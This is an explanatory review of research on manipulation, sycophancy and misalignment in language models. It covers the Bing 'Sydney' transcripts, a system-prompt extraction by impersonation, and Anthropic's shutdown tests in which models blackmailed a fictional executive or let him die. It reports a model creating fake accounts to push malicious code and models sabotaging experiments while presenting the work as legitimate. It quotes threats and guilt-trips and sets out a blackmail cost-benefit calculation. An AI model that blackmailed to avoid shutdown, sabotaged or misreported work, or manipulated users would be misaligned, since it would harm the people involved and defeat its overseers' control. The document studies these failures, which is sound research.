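The closest evidence from base models concerns who the model is replying to, rather than the character it plays. In *No Matter Who You Are*, Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026) tested whether models flatter because they are replying to somebody. On open-ended requests for advice, the base version of Gemma 2 scored 0.04 for validating the user's feelings, and the chat version scored 0.58. For Llama 3.1, the scores were 0.005 and 0.31. These are probably differences from human answers rather than plain rates, because one score elsewhere in the study is slightly negative.

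Sun and colleagues then looked for an internal feature that is more active when a model replies to a person than when it continues a text. Adding this feature to the chat version of Gemma 2 raised its validation score on moral dilemmas from 0.50 to 0.81. Adding the base model's own version of the feature to the base model left its score at 0.04. Both versions of the feature tracked who was addressing whom in a group conversation, so the base model represented the listener without flattering them. The researchers conclude that only post-trained models connect representing a listener with flattering them. Steering the Llama base model away from replying cut its rate of abandoned answers from 48% to 29%, which is an apparent exception.

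They also trained a base model on conversations with the label "user" replaced by "John". The resulting assistant was about as sycophantic toward people with other names as toward John, so it had learned to flatter whoever it was talking to.

*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) assigned 275 personas to 13 open-weight models prompted as assistants. Agreeable personas were clearly more sycophantic in some models, such as Llama 3.1, and hardly more so in others. With a generic assistant prompt, sycophancy rates ranged from 12% to 100%, and in some models an explicit persona lowered the rate.

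### If a prompt asks for a manipulator and gets one

A sceptic can say that such a result reveals nothing except that the model follows prompts. Whether this is right depends on how much of the behavior the prompt supplied:

- Requested: the prompt asks for manipulation, for instance for a letter that makes the son feel guilty.
- Suggested: the prompt gives the model a goal, a character or permission that makes manipulation useful or likely, but doesn't ask for it.
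- Unprompted: the prompt contains an ordinary task and the model manipulates anyway.

The sceptic is mostly right about requested manipulation. Say that a model with a manipulative disposition writes the letter 95% of the time and a model without one 90% of the time, because both are able and obliging. The evidence from one letter is the ratio of these chances:

P(letter | disposition) / P(letter | no disposition) = 0.95 / 0.90 ≈ 1.06

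Someone who started at 50% would now be 51% confident that the model has the disposition. Now suppose the user asks only for train times, and the reply contains a guilt trip 10% of the time if the model has the disposition and 0.5% of the time if it doesn't. The guilt trip is 20 times as likely with the disposition, so seeing one raises confidence from 50% to 95%. These numbers are invented, but in real tests too, manipulation is stronger evidence of the disposition when the prompt doesn't call for it.

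Manipulation produced on request still shows that the model can manipulate and that its safeguards didn't stop it. The result is more informative when the model goes beyond what the prompt asked for. If the prompt describes Ruth only as disappointed, and the model regularly has her threaten to change her will, the model has associated disappointment with threats. In a base model, that association is evidence of what the model learned from pretraining text.

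An unpleasant character may also not try to influence anyone. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) steered a model toward evil and sycophantic personas and tested whether it would try to persuade users unprompted. The model expressed the traits, but its persuasion attempts did not consistently increase, and they decreased slightly on several kinds of topics.

### Giving an assistant a hidden goal

The Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues (March 2026) compared manipulation that was requested with manipulation that was suggested. Its nine experiments covered public policy, finance and health, and involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants had at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro or, in the control group, read cards that favored one side.

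Gemini 3 Pro used a manipulative cue in 30.3% of replies when its instructions named cues to use, and in 8.8% when they gave only a hidden goal. The most common cues were appeals to fear, attacks on other groups and appeals to guilt. These rates cover only the policy conversations, because the team had checked its judge model only on that topic. The control group had no chatbot, so the study didn't measure how often the model uses such cues when it isn't given a goal.

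The model did not reliably influence participants more when it used more cues. On policy, talking to the model changed participants' beliefs more than the cards did, and the effect did not differ significantly between the two sets of instructions. Participants moved less toward the model's side in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more in those with attacks on other groups. These are correlations, and the model may have used guilt when a participant was already resisting. The effects also varied by topic and were largest in finance and smallest in health.

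*CogManip* (June 2026) also measured manipulation that the prompt suggested, although it calls one model's tendency "spontaneous". Its standard prompt called the model a "dialogue-guiding AI", gave it a hidden performance target and listed the user's vulnerabilities. GPT-4o played the user, with instructions to waver 30% to 60% of the time when a reply touched on a vulnerability. The judge model was told not to give a score of zero too easily. All of this probably raised the scores. In the DeepMind study, the model used more manipulative cues with simulated users than with real ones.

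*CogManip* is more useful for showing how a model responds when its instructions change. Telling DeepSeek-V3.2 to put objectivity and the user's autonomy first lowered its scores for fostering dependence by 1.41 points out of 10 and for emotional blackmail by 1.03. Instructions that added pressure to reach a target raised those scores by 0.70 and 0.36. With GPT-5.4, neither instruction made much difference to how well the simulated user resisted. Such comparisons partly answer the sceptic, because the amount of prompting a model needs before it manipulates is a property of the model.

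### Does a model have one general tendency to manipulate?

Zaman and colleagues (June 2026) varied the instructions more systematically, in 13,590 scenarios with six assistants. There were five framings, from a demand for honesty, through no instruction, to explicit permission to mislead. The researchers also varied the incentives and how hard it was to succeed honestly or otherwise. In each environment, they measured something different:

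| Environment | What counted as manipulation | What affected it most |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Overstating how much one values a good | Penalty for misstatement |
| Debate | Moving jurors toward a false claim | Jurors' earlier beliefs |
| Village | Keeping tokens out of a shared pool | Framing |
| Sales | Misleading or false answers about a product | Quality of the product |
| Committee | Overrating a favored candidate | Quality of the candidates |
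| Inbox | Burying emails on an awkward topic | Framing |

Under the framing that permitted manipulation, the correlation between model rankings averaged 0.055 across the ten pairs of the first five environments. This average excludes the inbox environment, which came later as a test of predictions from the other five. Four of the ten correlations were negative, including −0.60 between debate and the village, and none exceeded 0.55.

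Single correlations between six models are fragile. With d for the difference between a model's two ranks, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − Σd² / 35 for n = 6

If one model drops from first to last place and the other five each move up by one, Σd² is 25 + 5 = 30 and ρ falls from 1 to 0.14. The average over ten pairs is steadier, but it still depends on the same six models.

Zaman and colleagues conclude that models have no stable, general tendency to manipulate, but some of the disagreement between the rankings may come from how manipulation was measured. Keeping tokens back is selfish but not necessarily manipulative, and persuading jurors takes skill as well as willingness. Rankings made under explicit permission also don't show what the models do unprompted.

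Some behavior carried over between environments. For example, Llama 3.3 broke explicit prohibitions in two of them. In the inbox environment, it mishandled important emails on the awkward topic about 20 percentage points more often than other important emails, even when the instructions forbade treating them differently. When the instructions allowed it, the difference was 72 points. Claude Opus 4.7 showed almost no difference under any framing.

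### Drifting away from the Assistant

A long conversation can also change the character without anyone assigning a role. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured this in chat versions of Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3. They had each model answer 240 questions in 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and jester, and as its normal self. As with a persona vector, they then subtracted one average activation from another:

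axis = mean(default Assistant) − mean(fully played roles)

The result is a direction from other characters toward the Assistant. Lu and colleagues tested whether this direction already had a meaning before post-training by adding it to the activations of two base models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, while the models completed openings such as "My job is to". The models then wrote more often as therapists and consultants and less often about a religious purpose. The base models therefore already had a direction for helpful people, and post-training seems to have built on it.

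The team then had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The chat models stayed close to the Assistant in conversations about coding or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of the AI's own nature. The user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, so an emotional message can have an immediate effect. Users of Bing Chat also saw odd behavior in long sessions, but outside researchers couldn't measure its activations.

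Distance from the Assistant doesn't by itself make a character manipulative. Angels and demons were about equally far from it, but the demons gave more harmful answers. Across roles, distance correlated with harmful answers to later questions at 0.39 to 0.52, but those questions were about subjects such as ransomware, not pressure on the user.

The evidence on manipulation consists of a few conversations the researchers designed to go wrong. In one, Qwen 3 told a simulated user whose relatives were worried, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another, it promised to stay forever with a user who was cutting off all other contact. The users' messages strongly suggested such replies, although nobody had asked for flattery or encouragement to withdraw.

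Replaying the conversations with a limit on the drift gave more careful replies. For activations h, an axis v of length 1 and a minimum τ, the limit is

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

The formula raises the position on the axis, h · v, to τ if it is lower, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. In Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3, this reduced harmful answers to role-play prompts by nearly 60% without lowering the models' performance on the team's ability tests. In the replayed conversations, the models encouraged isolated users to seek other people's company. This is evidence that the drift contributed to the behavior, at least in these models.

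However, drift can't explain ordinary flattery. In tests by Sun and colleagues, chat models validated users far more than their base versions did, even without a long conversation or an assigned role. Limiting a model's drift from the Assistant character would not remove any flattery that is part of that character.

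## What does the Bing Chat "Sydney" episode show?

In February 2023, users of Microsoft's new search chatbot published conversations in which it insulted them, threatened them or tried to win their love. Nobody has identified a reward or instruction that encouraged this, so the episode is good evidence that a chatbot can produce manipulative text without a known incentive. It is much weaker evidence that pretraining was the cause, because the model also had later training that Microsoft has never fully described.

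### From the first complaint to the Roose conversation

The first known complaint came before the launch, on November 23, 2022, when a user in India named Deepa Gupta wrote on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had become rude. When Gupta mentioned reporting it, the chatbot responded with intimidation: "You are alone and powerless." Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not confirm that the replies were authentic but found them similar to what other users later saw. Microsoft said Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature it had been testing in India since late 2020.

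Microsoft announced the new Bing on February 7, 2023, and gradually let in users from a waiting list. On February 12, one of them asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. Bing answered that the film was not out yet and then insisted that the year was 2022. Programmer Simon Willison's *Bing* (2023) quotes much of the argument. When the user said that their phone showed 2023, Bing suggested that the phone might have a virus, which invites the user to doubt what they can plainly see. Later it guilt-tripped the user, saying "You have not been a good user." Finally, it gave the user an ultimatum to apologize, drop the subject or start again with a better attitude. One of the ready-made replies it offered the user began "I admit that I was wrong". Axios' *Bing chatbot's freakouts show AI's wild side* reports that many other users had similar arguments about the year.

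Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, had posed as an OpenAI developer, got Bing to print its hidden instructions (the text that Microsoft placed before each conversation) and published them. When he later asked Bing for its opinion of him, it searched the web, mentioned his posts and called him a potential threat. It wrote, "My rules are more important than not harming you," and threatened to report him to the authorities if he tried to hack it again. Bing also threatened the philosopher Seth Lazar in a message that, according to TIME, began "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you". The threats were empty because the chatbot could do little more than search the web and write text.

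The best-known conversation took place on the evening of Valentine's Day. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*, told The Ringer (2023) that he had seen screenshots of people testing the chatbot's limits. He talked to it for about two hours and asked about its "shadow self", the part of a personality that someone represses. At some point it began to declare its love for him. Pringle (2023), in *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is becoming a pushy pick-up artist*, quotes the main lines:

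- "You're the best person I ever met" is flattery, from a chatbot that did not know his name.
- "You're married, but you're not satisfied" contradicts Roose about his own life. Bing went on to claim that his wife did not love him.
- "You need to be with me, because I need to be with you" is an emotional appeal that turns a supposed need of the chatbot into an obligation for Roose.

Roose changed the subject several times, but Bing kept returning to the subject of love. He asked whether it was love-bombing him (overwhelming him with affection to gain influence over him), and it denied doing so.

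The users had prompted this behavior to different degrees. Von Hagen had asked Bing whether protecting its rules from him was more important than not harming him, so his question supplied the conflict and some of the wording of Bing's answer. Roose had asked for a dark side but not for a romance, and he resisted when Bing professed love for him. The *Avatar* conversation is the best evidence of a disposition, because it started with a request for film times.

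### Microsoft's explanation

On February 15, Microsoft said in *The new Bing & Edge* that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or respond to provocation in a tone the company had not intended. It suggested that this happened because long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes reflected the tone of the user's messages. The company added that this took a lot of prompting and that most users would never see it.

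Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive on the Bing project, gave a more specific diagnosis on Twitter. He said a fault in how the system labeled turns made the model lose track of who had said what. It could then predict the user's next message instead of replying to the user. This might explain a line such as "Please stop arguing with me", which an irritated user could well write, but not "I have been a good Bing", which belongs to the chatbot's side of the conversation.

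A model can also escalate an argument without any such fault, simply by predicting how the transcript will go on. Suppose the replies could come from a helpful assistant or from a character with a grudge, and the odds start at 99 to 1 in favor of the assistant. Suppose also that each hostile line in the transcript is three times as likely to come from the character with the grudge. These numbers are invented. After n hostile lines, the probability of that character is

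p = 3ⁿ / (3ⁿ + 99)

This gives 8% after two lines, 45% after four and 71% after five. The chatbot's own lines count too, so one irritable reply makes another more likely even if the user stays calm.

This fits the conversations better than the idea that Bing reflected the user's tone. The *Avatar* user remained polite, and Roose made no romantic advances. Lu and colleagues later measured a related drift away from the Assistant persona in other chat models, mainly in emotional conversations.

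On February 17, Microsoft responded by limiting users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, and the system cleared the earlier text. In the invented example, the last reply could then follow at most four hostile ones. Microsoft reported that most users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

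We can't tell from the limit whether length caused the strange replies. By late February, as Mollman describes, Bing was also declining to continue when users asked about its feelings or about Sydney, and either change could have reduced them. Length also seems to have played no part in the threat to von Hagen. That reply opens with "Hello, this is Bing", which the instructions he had published reserve for the beginning of a conversation, so the threat probably came in the first reply.

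### Was it GPT-4 without RLHF?

OpenAI's ChatGPT, public since November 30, 2022, had produced far fewer hostile transcripts. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern offered an explanation in a comment on *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, a collection of examples on the forum LessWrong. Gwern argued that Sydney was a GPT-4 model that Microsoft had hurriedly fine-tuned on sample dialogues, with little or no reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

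Gwern was right about GPT-4. When OpenAI announced that model in March 2023, Microsoft confirmed that the new Bing had been running an early version of it, as GeekWire reported. Gwern treated the absence of RLHF as confirmed too, but Microsoft's statement did not mention RLHF. The evidence for that part is indirect:

- Repetition: Sydney often wrote strings of nearly identical sentences. Base models tend to fall into such loops, while RLHF discourages them because human raters dislike them.
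- Time: Microsoft launched the chatbot less than two and a half months after ChatGPT came out, which is very little time to set up RLHF. But Gwern also notes that Microsoft's chief executive had seen the model in the summer of 2022.
- Microsoft's description: the fullest public account of the training that Gwern found mentions fine-tuning but nothing like RLHF.
- A warning: Gwern later cited a report in *The Wall Street Journal* that OpenAI had advised Microsoft against rushing. OpenAI had cautioned that it would take time to reduce inaccurate or bizarre responses.

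None of this is conclusive. "More training" need not mean RLHF, and another commenter pointed out that many practitioners consider reinforcement learning a kind of fine-tuning. In March, Parakhin mentioned that the chatbot's new modes used models with different fine-tuning and RLHF. Gwern took this as a sign that RLHF was new to Bing, but the remark is equally consistent with Microsoft having used RLHF from the start. Sydney probably had less RLHF than ChatGPT, though no public document establishes this.

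If Gwern is right, the lack of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) would explain why Sydney didn't recover once a conversation had gone wrong. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good conversations. An ugly argument is unlike any of those examples, so the model falls back on its pretraining prior, the behavior it learned from text in general. RLHF also penalizes the model's own bad replies, so it can teach the model to return to a helpful tone. But the lack of RLHF explains only why nothing stopped the hostility, so the hostile lines must have had another source.

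The LessWrong post's author, who had worked on the study by Perez and colleagues, was surprised at how poor the fine-tuning appeared to be. The post raises the more worrying possibility that Bing ran on a larger model and that such failures are harder to remove from larger models. In that case, Microsoft and OpenAI could have used the usual methods and found them insufficient. More RLHF would help if Gwern is right, but it might not if the post's hypothesis is correct.

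nostalgebraist pointed out that Sydney was remarkable for arguing with users, whereas the large Anthropic models in the study by Perez and colleagues tended to agree with them. OpenAI's base models had barely done so in the blogger's own tests. If the same held for Bing, Sydney's quarrels would suggest that it was close to a base model, as Gwern had proposed.

Gwern was unconvinced by the contrast. Sydney was usually polite and cooperative until an argument began, and a handful of published transcripts isn't enough to tell a model that agrees with users 50% of the time from one that agrees 75% of the time. The tests also used opinion questions rather than a dispute over a date. And Sydney was sycophantic in one sense. It flattered Roose lavishly while contradicting him about his own marriage, which shows that a model can flatter a user without deferring to them.

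### Where the character may have come from

Sydney wrote in much the same voice with different users, with emoji, wounded pride and short parallel sentences. A base model given different conversations should produce more varied characters, so something after pretraining probably made Sydney more consistent. Gwern suspected that the cause was dialogue data from Microsoft's earlier chatbots, perhaps including Xiaoice, a companion chatbot popular with young people in China. Nobody outside the companies seems to have seen that data.

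The replies quoted in Gupta's complaint have the same rhythm, which may be a clue to where the voice came from. According to Parakhin, Microsoft replaced the underlying model over time, starting with one of its own and ending with OpenAI's. If an older model wrote the replies to Gupta, the shared voice would point to shared fine-tuning data or instructions rather than to GPT-4's pretraining. Microsoft has not disclosed which model wrote them.

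The hidden instructions could also have shaped the character. Willison's early theory was that Microsoft had skipped RLHF and relied on instructions alone. He wondered whether an instruction to give "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging" replies could explain the strangeness. That instruction might encourage drama, but it hardly explains the insults.

The influence of the instructions is easier to see in von Hagen's case. The reply describes the rules as "confidential and permanent", as the instructions do, and repeats a rule against creative writing for politicians. The instructions also told Bing to suggest the user's next message, which explains why the *Avatar* user got buttons but doesn't explain why one of them contained a confession.

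People disagree about how much of the leaked text was genuine. Gwern thought the model had made up parts of it, while Willison found it more credible because several people had extracted effectively the same text by different methods. Parakhin indicated that the real instructions also included sample exchanges, which are missing from the leaked version. A few sample exchanges can set a chatbot's tone more firmly than a list of rules.

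Web searches also influenced the model's replies. Once the first transcripts had spread, a question about Sydney could bring articles about its outbursts into the text that the model was continuing, which made another outburst more likely. Gwern described this feedback loop at the time, and it may have contributed to the threat against von Hagen, whose posts Bing mentioned. It probably doesn't explain the *Avatar* argument, which began with a search for cinema times, and it can't explain a complaint from November 2022, before the transcripts spread.

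Finally, the model may have been imitating stories about AI. In one conversation, Bing failed to recall an earlier session and then asked, "Why do I have to be Bing Search?" Willison commented that the model had absorbed "far too much schlocky science fiction". Axios mentions another conversation in which Bing told a journalist that it wanted to be human. Machines with such longings are common in fiction. But the *Avatar* argument reads more like a customer service dispute, and the Roose conversation more like messages from a rejected lover, so if Sydney drew on pretraining text, it drew on more than stories about AI. Similarity to a genre is also weak evidence of where the behavior came from, because a dialogue dataset can contain the same clichés.

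Sydney is unlikely to have learned guilt-tripping and threats by imitating ChatGPT. According to the leaked instructions, the model's internal knowledge ended in 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release. Sydney is therefore a rare example of this behavior in a model whose pretraining text probably contained no ChatGPT replies. The text could still have contained conversations with older chatbots, and the fine-tuning data is unknown.

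### Incentives and selection

Sydney's messages could put pressure on readers even if the model intended nothing. It is hard to think of a reward that would have favored all of this behavior. Training a chatbot to prolong conversations might produce declarations of love, but not an ultimatum that threatens to end the conversation. Training on users' approval should have discouraged both. Still, there may have been an incentive that outsiders don't know about, because Microsoft hasn't published the fine-tuning data or the full instructions, or disclosed whether the launch version went through RLHF.

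The transcripts also can't show how often Bing behaved this way. People published the conversations that shocked or amused them, and many of the users were trying to provoke the chatbot. If one in 50,000 of a million conversations had turned hostile, there would have been 20 hostile transcripts, enough for a week of news coverage. The coverage might have looked much the same at a rate of one in 1,000. Microsoft reported that 71% of user ratings of Bing's AI answers were positive, but that figure covers ordinary search questions and is little evidence of how Bing behaved in long arguments.

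Forgery is a smaller problem. The LessWrong post included only examples with screenshots and described their shared quirks as hard for a person to fake, though it conceded that some examples might not be real. Willison at first thought the *Avatar* conversation looked like a prank, but accepted it because it matched other reports.

Microsoft and OpenAI could find out what pretraining contributed by giving the same opening messages to the base model and the fine-tuned model, with and without the hidden instructions, and counting the hostile replies. They don't seem to have published such a comparison.

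## Why did models threaten blackmail in shutdown tests?

In 2025, Anthropic found that leading models from several developers often blackmailed a fictional executive who was about to shut them down. The company now believes that its safety training did not cover such situations, so its model fell back on behavior from pretraining. The evidence for this gap is fairly good. Whether the blackmail came from stories about evil AIs in the pretraining data is less clear, because a model could also arrive at blackmail by working out how to achieve the goal in its instructions.

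### The test

Anthropic first described the test in the system card (a safety report) for Claude Opus 4. Researchers placed the model in a fictional company and gave it access to emails. In the passage Willison quotes in *Agentic Misalignment*, the emails imply that a new AI system will soon replace the model and that the engineer responsible for the replacement is having an affair. Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

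According to Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, the scenario left the model only two real options, blackmail or acceptance. The researchers had also encouraged the model to think about the long-term consequences of its actions.

In June 2025, Anthropic published results for 16 models from several developers. The test was now set at a company called Summit Bridge, where an executive named Kyle Johnson planned to shut down the AI that monitored the company's email. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a more extreme scenario, most of the models would cancel an emergency alert and let an executive die.

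All of these people and companies were fictional. Anthropic said it had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, whereas in real use a model could usually object or find another way. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), the company had not seen such blackmail in deployment. The 96% figure therefore applies to models forced into that choice and is weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would be threatened.

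Anthropic's researchers took the similar results across developers as a sign that no single company's methods caused the behavior. Pretraining is an obvious candidate, since these companies train on much of the same web text. But they also use similar post-training methods, and every model faced the same scenario, so either of these could also explain the similarity.

### Anthropic's diagnosis

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe three explanations that Anthropic considered for the behavior of the Claude 4 models:

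1. The training meant to make the model helpful, honest and harmless had accidentally rewarded such behavior.
2. The behavior had spread from other training, such as training for abilities.
3. Safety training had gaps, so the model did not learn how to act in these scenarios and reverted to its pretraining prior.

They now think the third explanation accounts for most of the behavior. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tools, but in the blackmail test the model read an inbox and sent emails on its own. They think the model continued the prompt as if it were the start of a dramatic story, acting as an AI in such a story would, and that it most likely learned how such an AI acts from science fiction. In a statement quoted by The Next Web, Anthropic's researchers more bluntly blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

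This diagnosis combines two claims, that safety training left a gap and that fiction about AI filled it. An experiment by Kutasov and colleagues supports the first. They trained an early version of Claude Sonnet 4 to handle harmful requests in chats. For some of the training they added descriptions of tools and more varied instructions, although the tools were no use for any of the requests. With these additions, the model improved somewhat faster on tests of blackmail and similar behavior. The additions only made the training look more like an agent's work, so the original training was probably too narrow.

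Another result suggests that blackmail does not require training on rewards. When the team gave a base model only a small round of supervised fine-tuning on general chat transcripts, with no extra documents about good behavior, the model apparently blackmailed in 65% of runs. The transcripts came from Anthropic's reinforcement learning data, so models already trained on rewards may have written some of them. But the transcripts were there to teach the chat format, and it is hard to see how they would have taught blackmail. The base models also could not have copied reports of the study, because Anthropic had pretrained them before publishing it.

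Kutasov and colleagues also argue against the first two explanations. They trained several versions of a small Claude model with reinforcement learning, and misaligned behavior decreased in all of them, including a version with no special preparation. If reinforcement learning had caused the problem, one would expect more of it to make the problem worse. However, they used only harmlessness tasks, which they chose as the most likely to help. The experiment doesn't show what Claude 4 learned from training on code and other abilities, so the second explanation remains more open than they suggest.

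The first explanation has a different weakness. Kutasov and colleagues found that the preference model they used for RLHF at the time was poor at evaluating how an AI should behave in such dilemmas. It might well have rewarded blackmail if the language model had tried it during training. But the safety training hardly included such situations, so there was little opportunity for this to happen.

### Giving the AI another name

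To look for evidence that the model was playing a character, Kutasov and colleagues changed the AI's name in a related test, where Claude Sonnet 4 had a chance to sabotage cancer research. The AI was called Claude in one version and had a randomly chosen name in others. The model misbehaved much more often under the random names, though it still misbehaved quite often when the AI was called Claude.

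Some researchers suggest that giving a model another name detaches it from the character that safety training shaped. The persona selection model would predict this, since a name is evidence about who is speaking. The name could also matter in the blackmail test, where the AI is an email assistant called Alex, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of blackmail under different names.

We also can't tell from the experiment which character replaces Claude. It might be a villain from science fiction or a ruthless human employee. There might also be no replacement character, if the model just pursues its assigned goal once the restraints associated with Claude's name are weaker.

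Training on invented stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced blackmail, which Kutasov and colleagues count as evidence for their diagnosis. The result shows that fiction can influence what the model does in the test. It is weaker evidence that fiction caused the blackmail, because such stories could teach a model restraint even if the blackmail had another cause.

### Desperation and calm

If the model draws on human characters when it writes a threat, its activations might show traces of those characters' emotions. In *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic researchers looked for such traces in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "afraid", "brooding" and "proud", and had the model write short stories in which characters feel each emotion. They then ran the stories through the model, recorded its activations and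 extracted a characteristic direction for each emotion, which they call an emotion vector.

In one check, researchers varied only the dose in a message from a user who had taken Tylenol and wanted advice. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active, even though the message contained no emotional words that could explain the change.

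In the blackmail test, the "desperate" vector first became active while the model was reading other people's emails, including one in which the executive begs an employee to keep quiet about his affair. It became active again as the model wrote its own response, and spiked when the model reasoned that only seven minutes remained and chose blackmail. When the model went back to routine emails, the vector's activity returned to normal. The model thus used the same vector for another character's desperation and for that of the character it was playing.

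The researchers then steered the model by adding or subtracting these vectors. They used an early, unreleased snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, which blackmailed in 22% of runs without steering, across a set of similar scenarios. The effects were:

- Adding "desperate" raised the rate of blackmail.
- Adding "calm" lowered it, and subtracting "calm" led to outbursts such as "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH."
- Subtracting "nervous" raised it, as if the model had lost an inhibition.
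- Adding a moderate amount of "anger" raised it, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair, which left it with nothing to threaten.

Anthropic reports that the model inherited these vectors from pretraining and that post-training changed how active they are. If so, representations from pretraining contribute to the blackmail, and they may reflect human characters as much as evil machines. Crime fiction often features a desperate person who threatens to reveal a secret, and the pretraining text contains far more stories about people than about AIs.

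Some researchers doubt that the vectors represent emotions. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that Anthropic's method can't separate an emotion from the situations in which it usually occurs. Stories about desperate people probably often involve deadlines and failed plans, so the "desperate" vector may represent running out of options. Adding it would then make the model represent the situation as more urgent, without giving the character an emotion.

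*World Properties without World Models* (2026) questions the significance of being able to read emotions from a model's activations. It replaced the activations with word vectors, which are lists of numbers that stay the same for a word in every context, and averaged them over each story. This crude method picked the right emotion out of 12 for 41% to 51% of stories on new topics, compared with 8.3% for random guessing. Neither criticism undermines the steering results, because adding the steering vectors did change how often the model blackmailed, though it is less certain what those vectors should be called.

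*Gemotions*, a replication on Google's Gemma 4, found much smaller effects. The model blackmailed in 86% of runs without steering, 89% with "desperate" added and 82% with "calm" added. These differences are in the expected directions, but if each condition had 100 runs, for example, chance alone would often produce gaps of 3 or 4 points. The 86% baseline also left little room for "desperate" to raise the rate.

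### Did the scenario invite blackmail?

One objection is that the researchers wrote most of a blackmail scene and the models only finished it. The inbox contains a deadline and evidence of an executive's affair, and the affair has no purpose in the scenario except as leverage. In real company email, such facts would be scattered among thousands of routine messages.

This is a good objection to treating 96% as a forecast, but it fits Anthropic's story explanation well. The more an inbox resembles a thriller, the more likely a threat is to come next, as with the envelope of photographs on the councilman's desk. This still doesn't explain why safety training didn't stop the assistant from writing the threat.

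More realistic tests have found less misbehavior. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four frontier models as coding assistants in a simulated AI lab and found no confirmed sabotage of research. Some scenarios included a threat to replace the model, and none of the models could reliably tell the test from real use. We would expect this result if bad behavior depended on an artificial scene. But the study tested for sabotage rather than blackmail, and at least some of the models were newer than Claude Opus 4, so better training could also explain the difference.

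A related idea is that the models knew the scenario was fiction and saw no harm in playing along. Results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) count against this as a general excuse. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code during a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and created fake accounts to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. However, a cyberattack by a later model differs from blackmail. A model can also follow the pattern of a story without believing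 that the people in it are imaginary.

### Could a model reach blackmail by planning?

The test instructions gave the model a strong goal, which it couldn't pursue if it was shut down. In reasoning that Kutasov and colleagues reproduce, a model wrote that its primary goal was to serve American interests, that being decommissioned would prevent this, and that the affair was its most effective leverage. It also wrote that this could count as blackmail. Anthropic's researchers said of the 2025 results that the models had "calculated it as the optimal path".

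Such a calculation needs no story. Let V be the value of continuing to pursue the goal, p the chance that the executive gives in, and c the weight that the model puts on not harming him. If accepting the shutdown achieves nothing for the goal, blackmail comes out ahead whenever

p · V > c

With the invented values V = 10 and p = 0.3, the left side is 3, so a model with c = 1 would blackmail the executive and a model with c = 20 would accept the shutdown. Safety training on chats could have taught the model to give harm a large weight when a user asks for something dangerous but a small weight when it chooses its own actions. If so, Anthropic is right about the gap, but science fiction may have played no part.

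The models' written reasoning can't establish why they threatened blackmail, because a scheming AI in a novel would reason the same way. The reasoning may also be an inaccurate account of what produced the answer.

Other results fit a pure planner less well. Changing the AI's name changed how often Sonnet 4 misbehaved in the sabotage test, even though its goal and options stayed the same. And the model steered strongly toward anger threw away its leverage, which a furious person might do but a good planner wouldn't. The two accounts can also be combined. The character the model is playing may determine how much weight it gives to harm, and the model may then plan competently within that character.

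To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers could keep the goal and the threat of shutdown but remove the drama. For instance, the leverage could be a dull billing error in a long, tedious inbox. If blackmail nearly disappeared, that would support the story explanation. If the rate stayed the same, planning would be the better explanation.

### What later models do

The Next Web reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the original blackmail test. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 on similar dilemmas, so its score is weak evidence of how it behaves in other situations. The company did not train later models on them, but Kutasov and colleagues caution that a zero on their current tests does not guarantee safe behavior elsewhere. Newer models' pretraining data may also include descriptions of the blackmail test, which would make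 the test easier for them to recognize.

Tests in other settings still turn up serious failures. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for them in simulations with 14 models from six developers. They found models that secretly sabotaged research, helped to hide fraud, deliberately mislabeled data and coached people to disclose confidential information. In one scenario, a project leader overruled Gemini 3.1 Pro's objections to an experiment, and in 11 of 20 runs the model sabotaged the experiment or its records while presenting the work as legitimate. The researchers had adjusted the scenarios until something went wrong, so the results don't show how often models do these things in ordinary use.

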